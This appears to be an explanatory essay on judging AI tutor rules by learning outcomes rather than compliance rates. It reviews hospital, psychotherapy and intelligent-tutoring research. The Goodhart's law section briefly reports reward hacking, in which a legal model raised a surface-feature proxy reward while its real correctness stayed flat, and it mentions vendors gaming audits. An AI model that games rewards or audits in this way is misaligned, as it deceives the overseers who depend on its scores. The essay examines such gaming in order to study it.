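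A tutoring rule could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a rule stops the tutor from giving answers, and the developer tracks how many problems students attempt. Most students attempt more problems, but they already know the method and gain little from the extra practice. A minority used to start work after seeing one problem solved. Without that example, some of them give up, and these are the students who most needed the practice. Learning falls even though the number of attempts rises and attempting problems helps on average.

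Randomly assigning the rule doesn't prevent this, because chance decides who gets the rule but not who attempts the problems. Yin and colleagues show that researchers can rule out the paradox if the surrogate's average effect on the outcome is large enough. In the table's example, control of the extra beats would have to raise survival by more than about 37 points, but it raises it by only 30. Researchers need outcome data from people who had the comparison treatment to calculate this threshold, so somebody still has to measure the outcome at least once.

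### Evidence from hospitals and therapists

Hospitals have long measured both what staff do and what happens to patients. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005; first published in 1966) divided these measures into three kinds that health researchers still use. Structure is the setting, such as equipment and staff qualifications; process is what clinicians do; and outcome is recovery, restored function or survival. For an AI tutor, the structure is the model and its instructions, the process is its replies, and the outcome is what students learn. Donabedian called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of care and warned that the links from structure to process and outcome were often not well established.

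*On the correlation between outcome indicators and the structure and process indicators* (Salampessy, Portrait and colleagues, 2021) used figures that Dutch hospitals must publish to compare ten measures of structure and process, such as the share of hip patients who got antibiotics on time, with 14 measures of outcome, such as infections and deaths. Only 27 of 204 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about ten. Of those 27, 16 were in the expected direction and 11 were in the opposite direction.

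Salampessy and colleagues stress that antibiotics still show strong effects against infection in trials on individual patients. A hospital with a bad infection rate may respond by tightening its procedures, for instance, and so have good process scores alongside poor outcomes. Some hospitals may also inflate their scores. But a patient who used the process scores to choose a hospital would learn very little about which one had better results. A school choosing a tutor by its compliance rate could be in the same position, even if the rule itself works.

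Psychotherapy is a closer parallel. Many therapists work from a manual, and trained raters listen to recorded sessions and score how closely each therapist follows it, much as a grader scores a chatbot. *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) combined 62 studies that compared such scores with how patients fared. It found no significant link between adherence to the manual and outcomes. Competence, or how skilfully the therapist used the methods, had a small positive correlation with outcomes (0.17), but only in studies that didn't account for several patients sharing one therapist. When raters judged adherence and competence together, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.23, depending on the type of study.

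An earlier meta-analysis, *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019), did find a link between adherence and outcomes in therapy for children, but the correlation was only about 0.1. Manuals may still be useful. Therapists might follow the manual more closely with patients who aren't improving, which would hide a real benefit. Therapists in research studies have also usually trained in the same method, so their adherence may vary too little to reveal much. Still, therapists' adherence hardly predicts how their patients fare, which is a reason to doubt that a chatbot's compliance rate will predict how its users fare.

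### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them to control the economy. This observation, now called Goodhart's law, also applies when a developer trains a tutor to get high scores from its grader.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split the law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. Each of them can spoil a compliance rate:

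- Regressional: the proxy and the goal are only partly related. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking a basketball team by height alone. The tutor with the highest compliance rate out of 20 is probably a decent tutor, but it's unlikely to be the best teacher.
- Extremal: the relationship holds in the normal range and fails beyond it. Raising compliance from 50% to 90% may help students, while getting the last few points may take a tutor so guarded that it won't confirm a correct answer.
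- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together without one producing the other. Good human tutors may hold back when they can see that a student is nearly there. Ordering a chatbot to hold back doesn't give it their judgement.
- Adversarial: someone games the measure, as a vendor could by tuning a tutor to the audit's test questions.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a legal model with a reward for surface features of legal writing, such as citations and legalese. As the model learned to sound more like a lawyer, this proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 scored replies. The true reward, which depended on correctness, stayed around zero throughout.

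Early in training, a high proxy score goes with real quality, but the two diverge as the model finds replies that merely look good, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), if large errors in the proxy are common compared with large real improvements, the top scorers are increasingly the systems with the biggest errors. Raising the score further stops helping and can then do harm. An outcome test is therefore more important for a developer who trains a tutor on the compliance grader's verdicts than for one who uses the grader only to check the tutor.

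### The case for judging some rules by compliance

Some rules are justified even if they don't improve an outcome. For example, a chatbot shouldn't tell a lonely user that it is human. Even if a trial found that users who believed the lie felt less lonely, most people would still think the developer ought to stop it, because users are entitled to the truth about what they are talking to. Similarly, a tutor that passes a student's confidences to an advertiser wrongs the student even if the student suffers no further harm. Following rules like these achieves their purpose, so the compliance rate measures what matters.

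Rules about consent are a partial exception, because the developer doesn't need to show that consent made anyone happier. But these rules are meant to ensure that users understand what they are agreeing to, and a chatbot can show everyone a notice that nobody reads. The developer should therefore check that users understood the notice.

Another objection is that some harms are too rare to study in a trial. Suppose a rule would halve a harm that happens to one user in 100,000. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, a trial would need about 4.7 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest chatbots have enough users, but the developer would also have to find out what happened to each one and leave half of them unprotected. An ethics board would be unlikely to approve that for a rule against giving suicidal people instructions for suicide.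 The developer has to rely on other evidence that the rule is sensible, and then make sure that the system follows it.

Even when a trial is possible, its result can be hard to use. Donabedian pointed out that many things besides medical care affect outcomes and that some outcomes take decades to appear. *Benchmarking Strategies for Measuring the Quality of Healthcare* adds that outcome measures become less informative, and process measures more useful, as the focus narrows from a whole health system to a single doctor. By the same reasoning, a school's yearly exam results would be a poor way to judge one sentence in a tutor's instructions. Researchers would need to run a randomised comparison or, failing that, check the tutor's behaviour.

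These are good reasons to keep compliance tests, but if a rule exists only for its benefits, its developer should still test whether it produces them. *Developing process measures in value-based healthcare* recommends measuring both processes and outcomes, since process measures alone can lead staff to improve the wrong things.

### Matching the test to the rule

A quick way to sort rules is to ask whether the developer should keep a rule even if a well-run trial found no benefit. If so, compliance is the main thing to test; otherwise, someone should run the trial.

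| Kind of rule | Example | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to the user | Don't claim to be human | Compliance, plus a check that users understood any notice |
| Protection against a rare, grave harm | Don't give instructions for suicide | Compliance on hard cases and in ordinary use, plus a review of reported incidents |
| A means to a common, measurable benefit | Don't give the answer | A randomised trial with an unaided test, with compliance measured alongside |
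| A means to a slow or hard-to-measure benefit | Encourage users to see their friends | A randomised trial with repeated surveys and records of what users do, with compliance measured alongside |

Many rules belong in more than one row. A rule to mention a crisis line is meant both to prevent rare deaths and to get more distressed people to seek help. A trial could never be large enough to count deaths, but it could measure how many users contact the line.

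Once a trial has shown that a rule works, a developer can reasonably rely on compliance tests for a while, provided the tutor and its users stay much the same. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors stretched even the arrhythmia trial too far, applying a result about heart-attack survivors to patients with quite different heart conditions. Evidence about an LLM tutor is also easy to stretch too far, because the tutor can change whenever its developer updates the underlying model. If the new version follows the rule just as often but writes worse hints, the compliance rate will stay the same while students learn less.

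## Classroom experiments on single tutoring rules

Researchers have tested single tutoring rules by adding or changing one in an intelligent tutoring system and comparing the new version with the old. *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning* (Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues) reviews four such experiments from the 2000s. All four concern metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, such as noticing that a step makes no sense and deciding what to do about it.

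Koedinger and colleagues wanted to know whether a rule changes what students do, whether students then learn more, whether the new habits outlast the rule, and whether those habits speed up later learning. None of the four experiments tested the last question. In the most ambitious one, on the Help Tutor, students' habits improved and the improvement outlasted the rule, but the students did not learn more.

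### The Help Tutor

The Geometry Cognitive Tutor, used in hundreds of American schools, offers the usual sequence of hints and a glossary of theorems. The logs showed that students mostly used the hints to get the answer. They spent less than a second on 68% of the hint levels before the last one, too short a time to read them. When they asked for a hint, they went on to the bottom-out hint, which gives the answer, 82% of the time. They also avoided help when they clearly needed it. After three errors on a step, they requested a hint only 34% of the time, and they hardly ever opened the glossary.

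The researchers responded by writing a model of good help-seeking with about 80 rules. Under the model, students should take enough time to read problems and hints. They should ask for help when a step is unfamiliar, when they don't know what to do, or when they have made an error they can't fix. They should try the glossary when a step is fairly familiar and ask for a hint about that step when it is unfamiliar.

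Some of these rules were wrong at first. For example, the original model required students to pause before every attempt. The researchers checked this rule against the logs and found that quick attempts by students who already had the skill were associated with large learning gains, so they changed the model to allow such attempts.

The Help Tutor compared each of a student's actions with this model and displayed a message when the student departed from it. It told students who rushed to "Try to slow down" and suggested a hint to those who were struggling without one. A student who guessed a geometry step correctly could still receive a message. Students were free to ignore the advice, and the designers chose not to block bad behaviour because they wanted students to form a habit they would keep. LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle* explains that students who learn Pythagoras' theorem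 from a tutor still remember it after the unit ends, so the same teaching methods might also produce lasting study skills.

*Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, the project web page of Roll, Aleven and colleagues, describes two classroom studies in which the comparison group used the ordinary geometry tutor. In the first, in May 2005, the other group received only the Help Tutor in addition, and students worked for about four and a half hours each. The second ran from February to April 2006 and took about 12 hours per student. Besides the Help Tutor, the other group also received a classroom lesson on using help, with video examples, and short exercises in which students predicted whether they could apply a theorem and then checked their prediction. The project page lists 60 students in the first study and 84 in the second, but the journal article *Improving students' help-seeking skills using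 metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system* (Roll, Aleven and colleagues, 2011) gives 58 and 67.

Students did use help better. They made fewer of the errors defined in the model, went to the bottom-out hint less often, and spent longer reading. Some of the improvement lasted into the month after the second study, when everyone was back on the ordinary tutor. Students who had received the extra support read a hint for an average of 12 seconds before asking for the next one, compared with 8 seconds for the others. They also seemed to stop earlier in the hint sequence, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

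The improvement had limits. Students became hardly more careful in their attempts at solving steps, and on a paper test with optional hints beside some of the questions, the Help Tutor group used the hints no better than other students. The group in the second study did give better answers when asked what a student *should* do in an awkward situation, such as when the tutor rejects an answer that seems right. This suggests they had learned the principles, even though they didn't apply them on the paper test.

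In both studies, both groups learned a good deal of geometry between the pre-test and the post-test, but the Help Tutor group learned about the same amount as the other group. This is more troubling than finding that a tutor reliably follows its rules but doesn't help students. The Help Tutor's developers also measured how students responded to the software, and found that responding roughly as intended made no difference to what the students learned.

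### Why better help-seeking didn't help

Roll and colleagues consider several explanations on the project page:

- The model may have targeted the wrong behaviour. In the first study it classed 17% of students' actions as errors, and students who made more of these errors improved less (a correlation of −0.42). That made the model look sound.
- Students' behaviour may have changed too little to affect their scores. The researchers would then have expected at least a slight trend in the right direction, but what they saw was a "virtual tie" across three units of work.
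- Poor motivation may cause both bad help-seeking and bad results. Students who don't care about geometry click through hints, and they also learn little geometry. A message that slows their clicking doesn't make them care.
- Students may have read the hints without thinking about them. The model checked how long a hint was on the screen, and had no way to check what the student did with it.

The second explanation is more plausible than the researchers suggested. With 67 students split about evenly between two groups, a simple comparison of test scores would reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 SD or larger. Adjusting for pre-test scores would lower that threshold somewhat. But even if the correlation of −0.42 were entirely causal, reducing help-seeking errors by 1 SD would raise learning by only about 0.4 SD. The studies are therefore good evidence against a large benefit but only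 weak evidence against a modest one.

Other findings fit the motivational explanation. In interviews, students often agreed with the Help Tutor's advice but disliked getting it. They also behaved no differently on the first action of a new step, before any message could appear. Koedinger and colleagues thought this meant students were following the messages without adopting the habit, although the longer reading times a month later suggest that students kept at least one habit.

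The rest of the geometry tutor also gave students a reason to guess, which the Help Tutor was meant to discourage. The program estimated their skill from their first action on each step. A right guess earned full credit, and a wrong one lowered the estimate no more than asking for a hint did.

If students weren't processing the hints, changing the hints might do more good than changing how students asked for them. Roll and colleagues pointed to earlier experiments that gave some support for this. Dutke and Reimer (2000) got better results from hints that gave a principle than from hints that gave instructions. Ringenberg and VanLehn (2006) found that a solved example of a similar problem may work better than ordinary hints. The Help Tutor's designers eventually questioned whether tutoring systems should concentrate on correcting how students use help.

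### Log studies that questioned the rule

Some of the same researchers later found evidence that the advice itself was partly wrong. In *On the Benefits of Seeking (and Avoiding) Help in Online Problem-Solving Environments* (2014), Roll, Baker and colleagues examined detailed logs from 38 high school students who had used the Geometry Cognitive Tutor for two months. They compared whether a student asked for help on each step with how well that student did on later steps requiring the same skill. Students with little knowledge of a skill did better afterwards if they had tried the step than if they had asked for a hint.

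The Help Tutor would have told those students to ask for a hint, because its model treated an unfamiliar step as the clearest case for one. One possible reason this plausible advice fails is that a student who knows almost nothing about a theorem may not understand a hint that mentions it, while a failed attempt at least shows the student what doesn't work.

This finding is a correlation, since nobody randomly assigned students to try a step or ask for a hint. Students who ask for a hint on a hard step may be more confused than those who try it, or more eager to finish, and either could explain why they do worse later. The earlier evidence for the Help Tutor's model was also only correlational, and when the researchers tested that model in an experiment, students' learning didn't improve.

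Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) found in a tutor's logs that students who spent a long time on the bottom-out hint tended to learn more. Clicking straight through to that hint had seemed an even clearer case of bad behaviour, but Koedinger and colleagues suggest that a small number of students do so to turn the problem into a worked example, and then work out for themselves why the answer is right.

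Some students click quickly to reach the answer and then stop to think about it, while others copy it and move on. Their logs look the same until the answer appears. A rule that penalises fast clicking treats both groups alike, and so does a rule that withholds the answer from everyone. A rule that depended on what students do after seeing the answer could separate them, though a long pause might also mean that the student is looking at a phone.

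### Rules that raised learning

In other experiments, a prescribed behaviour did lead to more learning. Aleven and Koedinger (2002), who also worked with the Geometry Cognitive Tutor, worried that students were getting answers by shallow means, such as assuming that two angles are equal because they look equal in the diagram. They built a version that made students explain every step by naming the theorem behind it, either by typing the name or by picking it from a glossary of about 25 theorems. The tutor marked each explanation right or wrong, gave hints on request, and wouldn't move to the next problem until the explanations were correct.

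The comparison group used the standard tutor for the same amount of time. Explaining takes a while, so the students who had to explain got through only about half as many ordinary steps. On a test with three kinds of question, the results were:

| Test question | Result |
|---|---|
| Find the angle, as in the tutor's problems | No difference |
| Name the theorem that justifies the answer | Explainers gained more |
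| Say whether there is enough information to find the angle | Explainers gained more |

The theorem question favours the explainers, because only they had practised it. The question about missing information is a fairer test, because it was new to both groups and a student who judges angles by eye will get it wrong. The explainers also did as well as the others on ordinary problems, with half as much practice.

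Later work showed that the rule's effect depended heavily on how the tutor enforced it. In one version, the tutor asked students to type explanations in their own words but didn't respond to what they wrote. Most students ignored the requests, and good explanations were rare. When the researchers added feedback on the explanations, students learned to explain better and did no worse at problem-solving. A test that only checked whether the tutor asked for explanations would have given both versions the same score.

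Tutoring systems usually correct a mistake at once. Corbett and Anderson (2001) found that immediate feedback made learning more efficient without harming results, but other researchers argue that a delay gives students the chance to catch their own errors. Mathan and Koedinger (2005) tested letting learners see the consequences of a mistake before helping them find the cause.

The subject was Excel formulas. Suppose cell B2 holds an hourly wage of $10, and the cells in column A hold the hours people worked. The learner writes a formula that multiplies the first person's 20 hours by B2 and correctly gets $200. But when the learner copies the formula down a row, Excel shifts both references down a row too. The copied formula multiplies the second person's 30 hours by the first person's $200 and gives $6,000 instead of $300. Typing B$2 in the original formula would have kept the reference on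 B2.

One version of the tutor stepped in as soon as the learner entered the faulty formula. The other waited until the learner had copied it and an obviously wrong result appeared on the screen. If the learner didn't then fix the error, the tutor gave hints about what had gone wrong and why. The participants were temporary office workers who were randomly assigned to one version and trained for nearly three hours. On a test straight afterwards, those whose tutor had waited scored 88%, and the others scored 79%. A week later, on problems that required them to apply what they had learned in new ways, the scores were 74% and 60%.

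These are large differences, but the experiment didn't isolate the delay. The hints changed along with their timing, and Koedinger and colleagues suspect that a delay without the guided reasoning would not have helped. They also point out that errors in this task are easy to notice. Waiting might achieve nothing with less visible errors, such as confusing mass with weight, where the student sees no absurd result on the screen. Unlike the others, this experiment didn't take place in a real course.

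### Discouraging "gaming the system"

Some students make progress in a tutoring system by clicking for hints until the answer appears, or by entering 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn until one is right. Researchers call this gaming the system. In several studies the students who did it learned less, so a rule against it seems worthwhile.

Baker and colleagues (2006) tested one such rule by adding a cartoon character called Scooter to a middle-school maths tutor. A program trained on earlier data detected when students were gaming the tutor on steps they didn't understand. Scooter looked happy while students worked properly and increasingly annoyed when they gamed. If a student got an answer by gaming, Scooter gave them extra exercises on the material they had skipped.

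The study took place in five classes at two schools near Pittsburgh, with 51 students in each condition and 80 minutes of work on scatterplots. The researchers had human observers, not the detector, judge who was gaming, so that the measure would be independent of Scooter. The observers saw 33% of students gaming in the comparison group and 18% in the Scooter group, but the difference was only marginally significant. The students who still gamed did so about as much as before. On average, students with Scooter learned no more than students without it.

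The third of students who got the most extra exercises began behind their classmates and had caught up by the post-test. Chance could account for some of this, because low scorers on one test often move closer to the average on the next. But in the comparison group, the heavier gamers started behind and fell further behind, so the exercises may well have helped. Scooter's angry faces had no such association with learning. Perhaps the extra teaching was the useful part of the rule and the disapproval only annoyed students, since those who received Scooter's interventions generally disliked him.

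Other researchers tried gentler methods. Walonoski and Heffernan (2006) displayed charts of gaming on the student's screen, where the teacher could see them too. Arroyo and colleagues (2007) gave students advice between problems, in a system called ProgressTips.

| System | Effect on gaming | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Scooter | Fewer students gamed | No overall difference |
| Walonoski and Heffernan's charts | Gaming fell, and stayed lower in later units | Not measured |
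| ProgressTips | Students gamed in different ways, but no less | Improved |

A developer who judged these systems by how much gaming they prevented would have rejected ProgressTips, the only one of the three that raised average learning. Students with ProgressTips also came to like the tutor and the subject better. Gaming may be more a symptom of something else than a cause of poor learning, or students who stop gaming may replace it with an equally useless habit.

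Boredom is one plausible cause of gaming. In two studies, bored students were about twice as likely as others to start gaming within the next three minutes. In a year of data from a middle-school tutor, differences between lessons accounted for 55% of the variation in gaming, while stable differences between students accounted for at most 16%. If the lessons themselves cause gaming, rewriting dull or confusing ones could reduce it more than any rule addressed to the student.

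### Why some rules worked

Koedinger and colleagues offer a few hypotheses about why the self-explanation and error-correction rules did better than the Help Tutor and Scooter. One is that the successful rules made the behaviour part of the task. Students couldn't finish a geometry problem without explaining it, or complete the Excel exercise without fixing the formula. The behaviour required by the Help Tutor and Scooter slowed students down, and they could do without it. Another is that the successful rules were narrower. Each required one behaviour, whereas the Help Tutor could comment on dozens of different lapses, and students may have lost sight of the overall point.

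Another difference, which seems at least as important, is that the rules that worked required students to do some of the thinking they would later need on the test. Naming a theorem or tracing a wrong formula makes a student think about geometry or spreadsheets, but a student can wait four more seconds before clicking without thinking about either.

Koedinger and colleagues acknowledge that four experiments can't settle which of these differences mattered, because the systems differed in so many ways at once. Their summary is also a little generous in counting Scooter among the systems that improved learning. It relies on results from the students who received extra exercises, even though the two conditions didn't differ overall.

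### The assistance dilemma

All of these rules are attempts to deal with the assistance dilemma, the problem of when a tutor should help and when it should hold back. LearnLab describes the dilemma as a central battleground of the "education wars", with supporters of direct instruction on one side and supporters of discovery and learning by doing on the other. The experiments don't vindicate either side, and a simple inequality helps to explain why. A tutor should withhold a hint if

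*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *H*

Here *p* is the chance that the student works out the step alone, *S* is what the student learns by succeeding, *F* is what the student learns by failing, and *H* is what the student would learn from the hint. Suppose, using invented values, that *S* = 3, *F* = 1 and *H* = 2. A student with a 70% chance of success gains 2.4 on average by trying, so the tutor should withhold the hint. A student with a 20% chance gains only 1.4 by trying, so the tutor should give it. The Help Tutor followed this common-sense advice.

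But *H* also depends on the student. If the weaker student barely understands the hint, *H* might be 0.8, and trying becomes the better choice again. That would produce the pattern Roll and colleagues found among students with little skill. *H* is also higher for someone who studies a bottom-out hint than for someone who copies it. *F* can change too. In the Excel experiment, a failed attempt became more valuable because the learner could see the resulting errors and got help tracing them.

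A student who struggles for ten minutes before succeeding might have learned more by reading three solved problems in that time. Frustration is also harmful if it leads the student to give up on the next step.

In the meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and others, beginners did better with more support, which appears to conflict with the 2014 log study. The two findings may be compatible, because "support" in the meta-analysis could mean much more than a short hint. A fully worked example may help a beginner most, an attempt less, and a cryptic hint least. If so, a tutor that gives hints but never solutions offers beginners the least useful of the three.

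An intelligent tutoring system already estimates *p* from a student's record when it applies a mastery rule. Selection bias prevents researchers from estimating *F* or *H* from the logs, so they have to vary the help at random. An instruction such as "never give the answer" avoids the calculation by setting the same limit on help for every student at every step. Adding conditions to a rule doesn't guarantee a better result. The Help Tutor had about 80 conditions, adjusted to each student's estimated skill, but it may still have sent beginners to hints when they would have learned more by trying.

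## Large trials of tutoring systems and their usage logs

The Help Tutor experiments changed one part of a tutoring system, but each involved fewer than a hundred students. The largest trials of tutoring systems followed thousands of students in ordinary schools for whole school years, with usage logs. In those trials, however, the researchers gave schools either a complete system or nothing new, so the effect of any one rule can't be separated from the effects of the rest of the system.

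### The Cognitive Tutor trial

Cognitive Tutor Algebra I is a commercial successor to PAT, the Pittsburgh algebra tutor. PAT's early users all moved to the next lesson together, but Cognitive Tutor applies a mastery rule to each section of the course.

In 2007 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, won a federal grant of about $6 million to test the course. It recruited 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven states, grouped similar schools in twos and threes, and randomly chose which schools in each group would get the course. The rest kept their existing algebra textbooks. Nearly 18,700 high school students and 6,800 middle school students took part. Each school stayed in the trial for two years, with new students in the second year.

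According to the What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016), the course included software, textbooks and four days of training for teachers. Students were supposed to spend two days a week on the software and three on classroom activities led by the teacher. Schools otherwise received only the help any customer would get, because RAND wanted to know how the course performed in normal use.

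At the end of the year, students took a standardised algebra exam. Sales and Pane (2017), in *The Role of Mastery Learning in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, give the estimated effects with their 95% confidence intervals:

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| High schools | −0.10 ± 0.2 SD | 0.22 ± 0.2 SD |
| Middle schools | −0.03 ± 0.2 SD | 0.19 ± 0.3 SD |

Only the high schools' second-year result is distinguishable from zero, and only barely. The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, reports it as a significant gain in *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*. But testing several results makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance, and after correcting for this, the What Works Clearinghouse's *Cognitive Tutor* (2016) does not count the gain as statistically significant. The trial is decent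 but not conclusive evidence that the course can help high school students a little.

### What happened to the mastery rule

Israni, Sales and Pane (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, used the software's logs to see how closely schools' use of the course matched what its designers intended. They had good logs for both years from 18 of the high schools that used the course, with 4,460 students in total.

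There were several ways a student could leave a section without mastering it. A student who ran out of problems moved to the next section automatically, because the designers didn't want anyone stuck forever. A teacher could also override the software and move a student to any other section. Some students stopped using the software for good partway through a section.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
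| Median time on the software | 33.5 hours | 23.8 hours |
| Median problems worked | 309 | 228 |
| Median units worked | 9 | 10 |
| Sections ending in mastery | 85% | 81% |
| Sections ending because the problems ran out | 13% | 15% |
| Sections ending because a teacher moved the student | 0.8% | 2.1% |

Students also followed the standard order of topics less closely in year two. Many schools in Texas, Kentucky and Michigan had asked for customised versions of the course, usually to fit state standards or the dates of state tests. Equations with a variable on both sides come 17th in the standard order, and more students worked on them in year two than in year one, even though students did less work overall.

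Year two was worse by nearly all the designers' standards. Students spent less time on the software, skipped around more and mastered a smaller share of what they started. Yet year two was when the course appeared to work, and a developer who had only the logs would probably have guessed the opposite.

### Did breaking the rule help?

The comparison between years can't show that the mastery rule was holding students back, or that teachers improved the course by ignoring it, though Israni and colleagues raise the possibility that flexibility helps. RAND randomly assigned schools to the course, but the comparison between years wasn't randomized, and a lot besides the overrides changed from one year to the next.

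The most obvious change is that teachers had a year's practice. A teacher who knows the software well may teach better with it and also feel freer to override it. In that case overrides and test scores would rise together even if every override did some harm. The customised courses are another possible explanation, since they may have covered more of the tested topics before the exam.

The rule's use also changed little. Overrides ended about one more section in every hundred than they had in year one, which is very little to explain a swing of 0.3 SD. About a quarter of the fall in mastery came from sections that students left unfinished when they stopped using the software.

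The averages also conceal large differences between states. In Texas, the share of sections ending in mastery fell from 84% to 59%, and overrides rose from 3% of sections to 14%. In the other states combined, mastery fell only from 85% to 83%. Time on the software rose in Michigan, Louisiana and Connecticut. If the benefit came from overriding the rule, it should have been concentrated in Texas, but the overall result for year two comes from all the high schools in the trial, including many that weren't among the 18 with good logs.

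Israni and colleagues then compared students who had the same teacher and found the opposite pattern. Students who had been moved on by their teacher at least once scored 0.15 SD lower on the final exam than classmates who never had been, after adjusting for scores at the start of the year, family income and other characteristics. The gap is about three-quarters the size of the course's benefit in year two.

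This comparison is better than the comparison between years because it holds the teacher, school and year constant. But teachers had reasons for choosing which students to move. In about 40% of overrides, at least three-quarters of the class had already finished the section, which suggests that the teacher was helping a straggler catch up, and stragglers might have scored lower anyway. The researchers estimated that an unmeasured difference as important as students' starting scores would widen the margin of error to 0.14 SD, so the effect could be anything from almost no harm to a harm of 0.29 SD.

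Across the whole sample, students with more overrides made slightly larger gains between the two tests, but within classrooms they did worse. This could happen if teachers or schools that used overrides freely had other advantages. Overriding seems to have been largely a matter of school policy. Differences between schools and between states accounted for half of the variation in overrides in year one and almost two-thirds in year two, while differences between students accounted for 3% or less.

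There is no reason to expect all overrides to have the same effect. Some teachers used them to help a student who was stuck. Others moved a whole class on the same day, or took nearly everyone out of a section they apparently thought wasn't worth the time. The estimated effect varied a lot between classrooms, and in some it was positive.

### Principal stratification

Researchers can also use the logs to test whether the course helped most where the mastery rule worked as intended. If the software is effective because of mastery, students who mastered most of their sections should have benefited most.

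Students in the comparison schools never used the software, so they have no mastery record. Comparing the successful users with the entire comparison group would reintroduce selection bias, since students who master a lot of algebra sections tend to be good at algebra. A statistical method called principal stratification addresses this problem by grouping students by how they *would* use the software if they had it. Random assignment can't affect how a student would use it, so each group should be equally common in both sets of schools.

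An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose half of all students would master most of their sections and half would often run out of problems first. Their average exam scores are:

| | With the software | Without it | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would master most sections | 70 | 67 | 3 |
| Would often run out of problems | 50 | 44 | 6 |
| All students | 60 | 55.5 | 4.5 |

The software helped both the stronger and the weaker students, and it helped the weaker students more. Someone who compared each group of users with the overall average of 55.5 in the comparison schools would wrongly conclude that it raised the stronger students' scores by 14.5 points and lowered the weaker students' by 5.5.

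In a real trial nobody can see which comparison students belong in which row, so researchers have to estimate it. Sales and Pane did this for 5,308 high school students from year two. Their method has four main steps:

1. Measure how readily each student with the software mastered sections.
2. Work out how that tendency relates to things known about students before the trial, such as their first test score.
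3. Use the same relationship to predict the tendency of each student without the software. Random assignment justifies this.
4. Estimate how the gap in exam scores between the two groups changes as the tendency rises.

The first step is harder than it sounds. A student who masters eight easy sections out of ten isn't the equal of one who masters eight hard ones, and a percentage based on three sections means very little. Sales and Pane therefore borrowed a formula from exam scoring, the Rasch model:

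chance of mastery = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*η* − *δ*))

Here *η* (eta) is the student's tendency to master sections and *δ* (delta) is the difficulty of the section. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. A student whose tendency is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance. The quantity they wanted was the average benefit for students with a given tendency:

*τ*(*η*) = average of (score with the software − score without it) among students with tendency *η*

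The benefit appeared to be smaller for students who mastered sections more readily. The estimated benefit was 0.083 SD smaller at the 75th percentile of the tendency to master sections than at the 25th, but there may be no difference (95% interval from 0.212 SD smaller to 0.045 SD larger). There was no sign that running out of problems kept the students it happened to most from benefiting.

Sales and Pane caution that students who often failed to master sections had also started the year with lower scores, and the course might help weaker students for reasons unrelated to mastery. Principal stratification can suggest which students benefit from the existing system, but it can't show what would happen to the same students under a different mastery rule, because nobody changed the rule.

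The method also depends on predictions that nobody can check directly. Known characteristics explained only about 39% of the variation in students' tendency to master sections, so the method relies on the statistical model for the rest. Sales and Pane tested their model on artificial data with a known answer, and it recovered that answer when the true relationship was a straight line, as the model assumes. This is some reassurance, but weaker support than an experiment would give.

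### The ASSISTments trials

ASSISTments is a free homework platform developed at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts. Students type in their answers to maths problems, usually from their own textbook, and learn at once whether they are right. Many problems come with hints. The next morning the teacher can see which problems students struggled with and which wrong answers were common. The platform also offers practice sets with a mastery rule, under which a student keeps going until they get a number of answers in a row right, such as three, that the teacher has chosen.

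Roschelle, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement*, tested ASSISTments in Maine, which gives every seventh-grader a laptop to take home. They randomly assigned schools to use ASSISTments or continue their usual homework, and promised the comparison schools the same platform and training two years later. To allow for teachers' inexperience, they gave teachers a year to learn the system with one set of students and measured only the next year's students.

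The final analysis covered 2,850 students in 43 schools. On a standardised maths test, students in the ASSISTments schools scored 0.18 SD higher. They used the platform for an average of 14 hours over the year, less than the 18 to 24 hours the researchers had expected. Students who started at or below the median gained 0.29 SD and those above it gained 0.12 SD.

Maine is rural and mostly white, so a second trial took place in 63 schools in North Carolina. It used local coaches instead of the platform's developers. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Efficacy of ASSISTments Online Homework Support for Middle School Mathematics Learning* describes the plan to use the state's maths test in spring 2020. The pandemic closed the schools, and the state cancelled the test. Only 43% of the teachers with ASSISTments kept using it remotely.

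The researchers followed the students for another year instead. According to the Overdeck Family Foundation's *Long-Term Effects of an Online Math Tool on U.S. Adolescents’ Achievement*, which summarises the published results, students from the ASSISTments schools were still 0.10 SD ahead at the end of eighth grade. About 21.5% of them reached the state's proficiency standard, compared with 15.8% of the others. This is a respectable result for a programme that had ended a year earlier, after a badly disrupted spring. The Maine trial tested students while they were still using the platform, so this study isn't an exact replication of it.

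Weaker students gained more in the Maine trial, but in the North Carolina trial there were marginal signs that stronger students gained more. A developer who had read only the Maine results might have written a rule giving more support to weaker students and thought the evidence was solid. Estimates of differences between subgroups are much less certain than estimates of overall averages, so basing a rule on them after one trial is risky.

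### Why some studies find much larger effects

Before the Maine trial, a small experiment with ASSISTments found an effect of 0.6 SD. It involved 28 students and four days of lessons, and the experimenter had helped write the test.

| Study | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments, 28 students, four days | Written for the experiment | 0.6 SD |
| ASSISTments in Maine, one school year | Standardised | 0.18 SD |
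| ASSISTments in North Carolina, a year after use ended | State exam | 0.10 SD |
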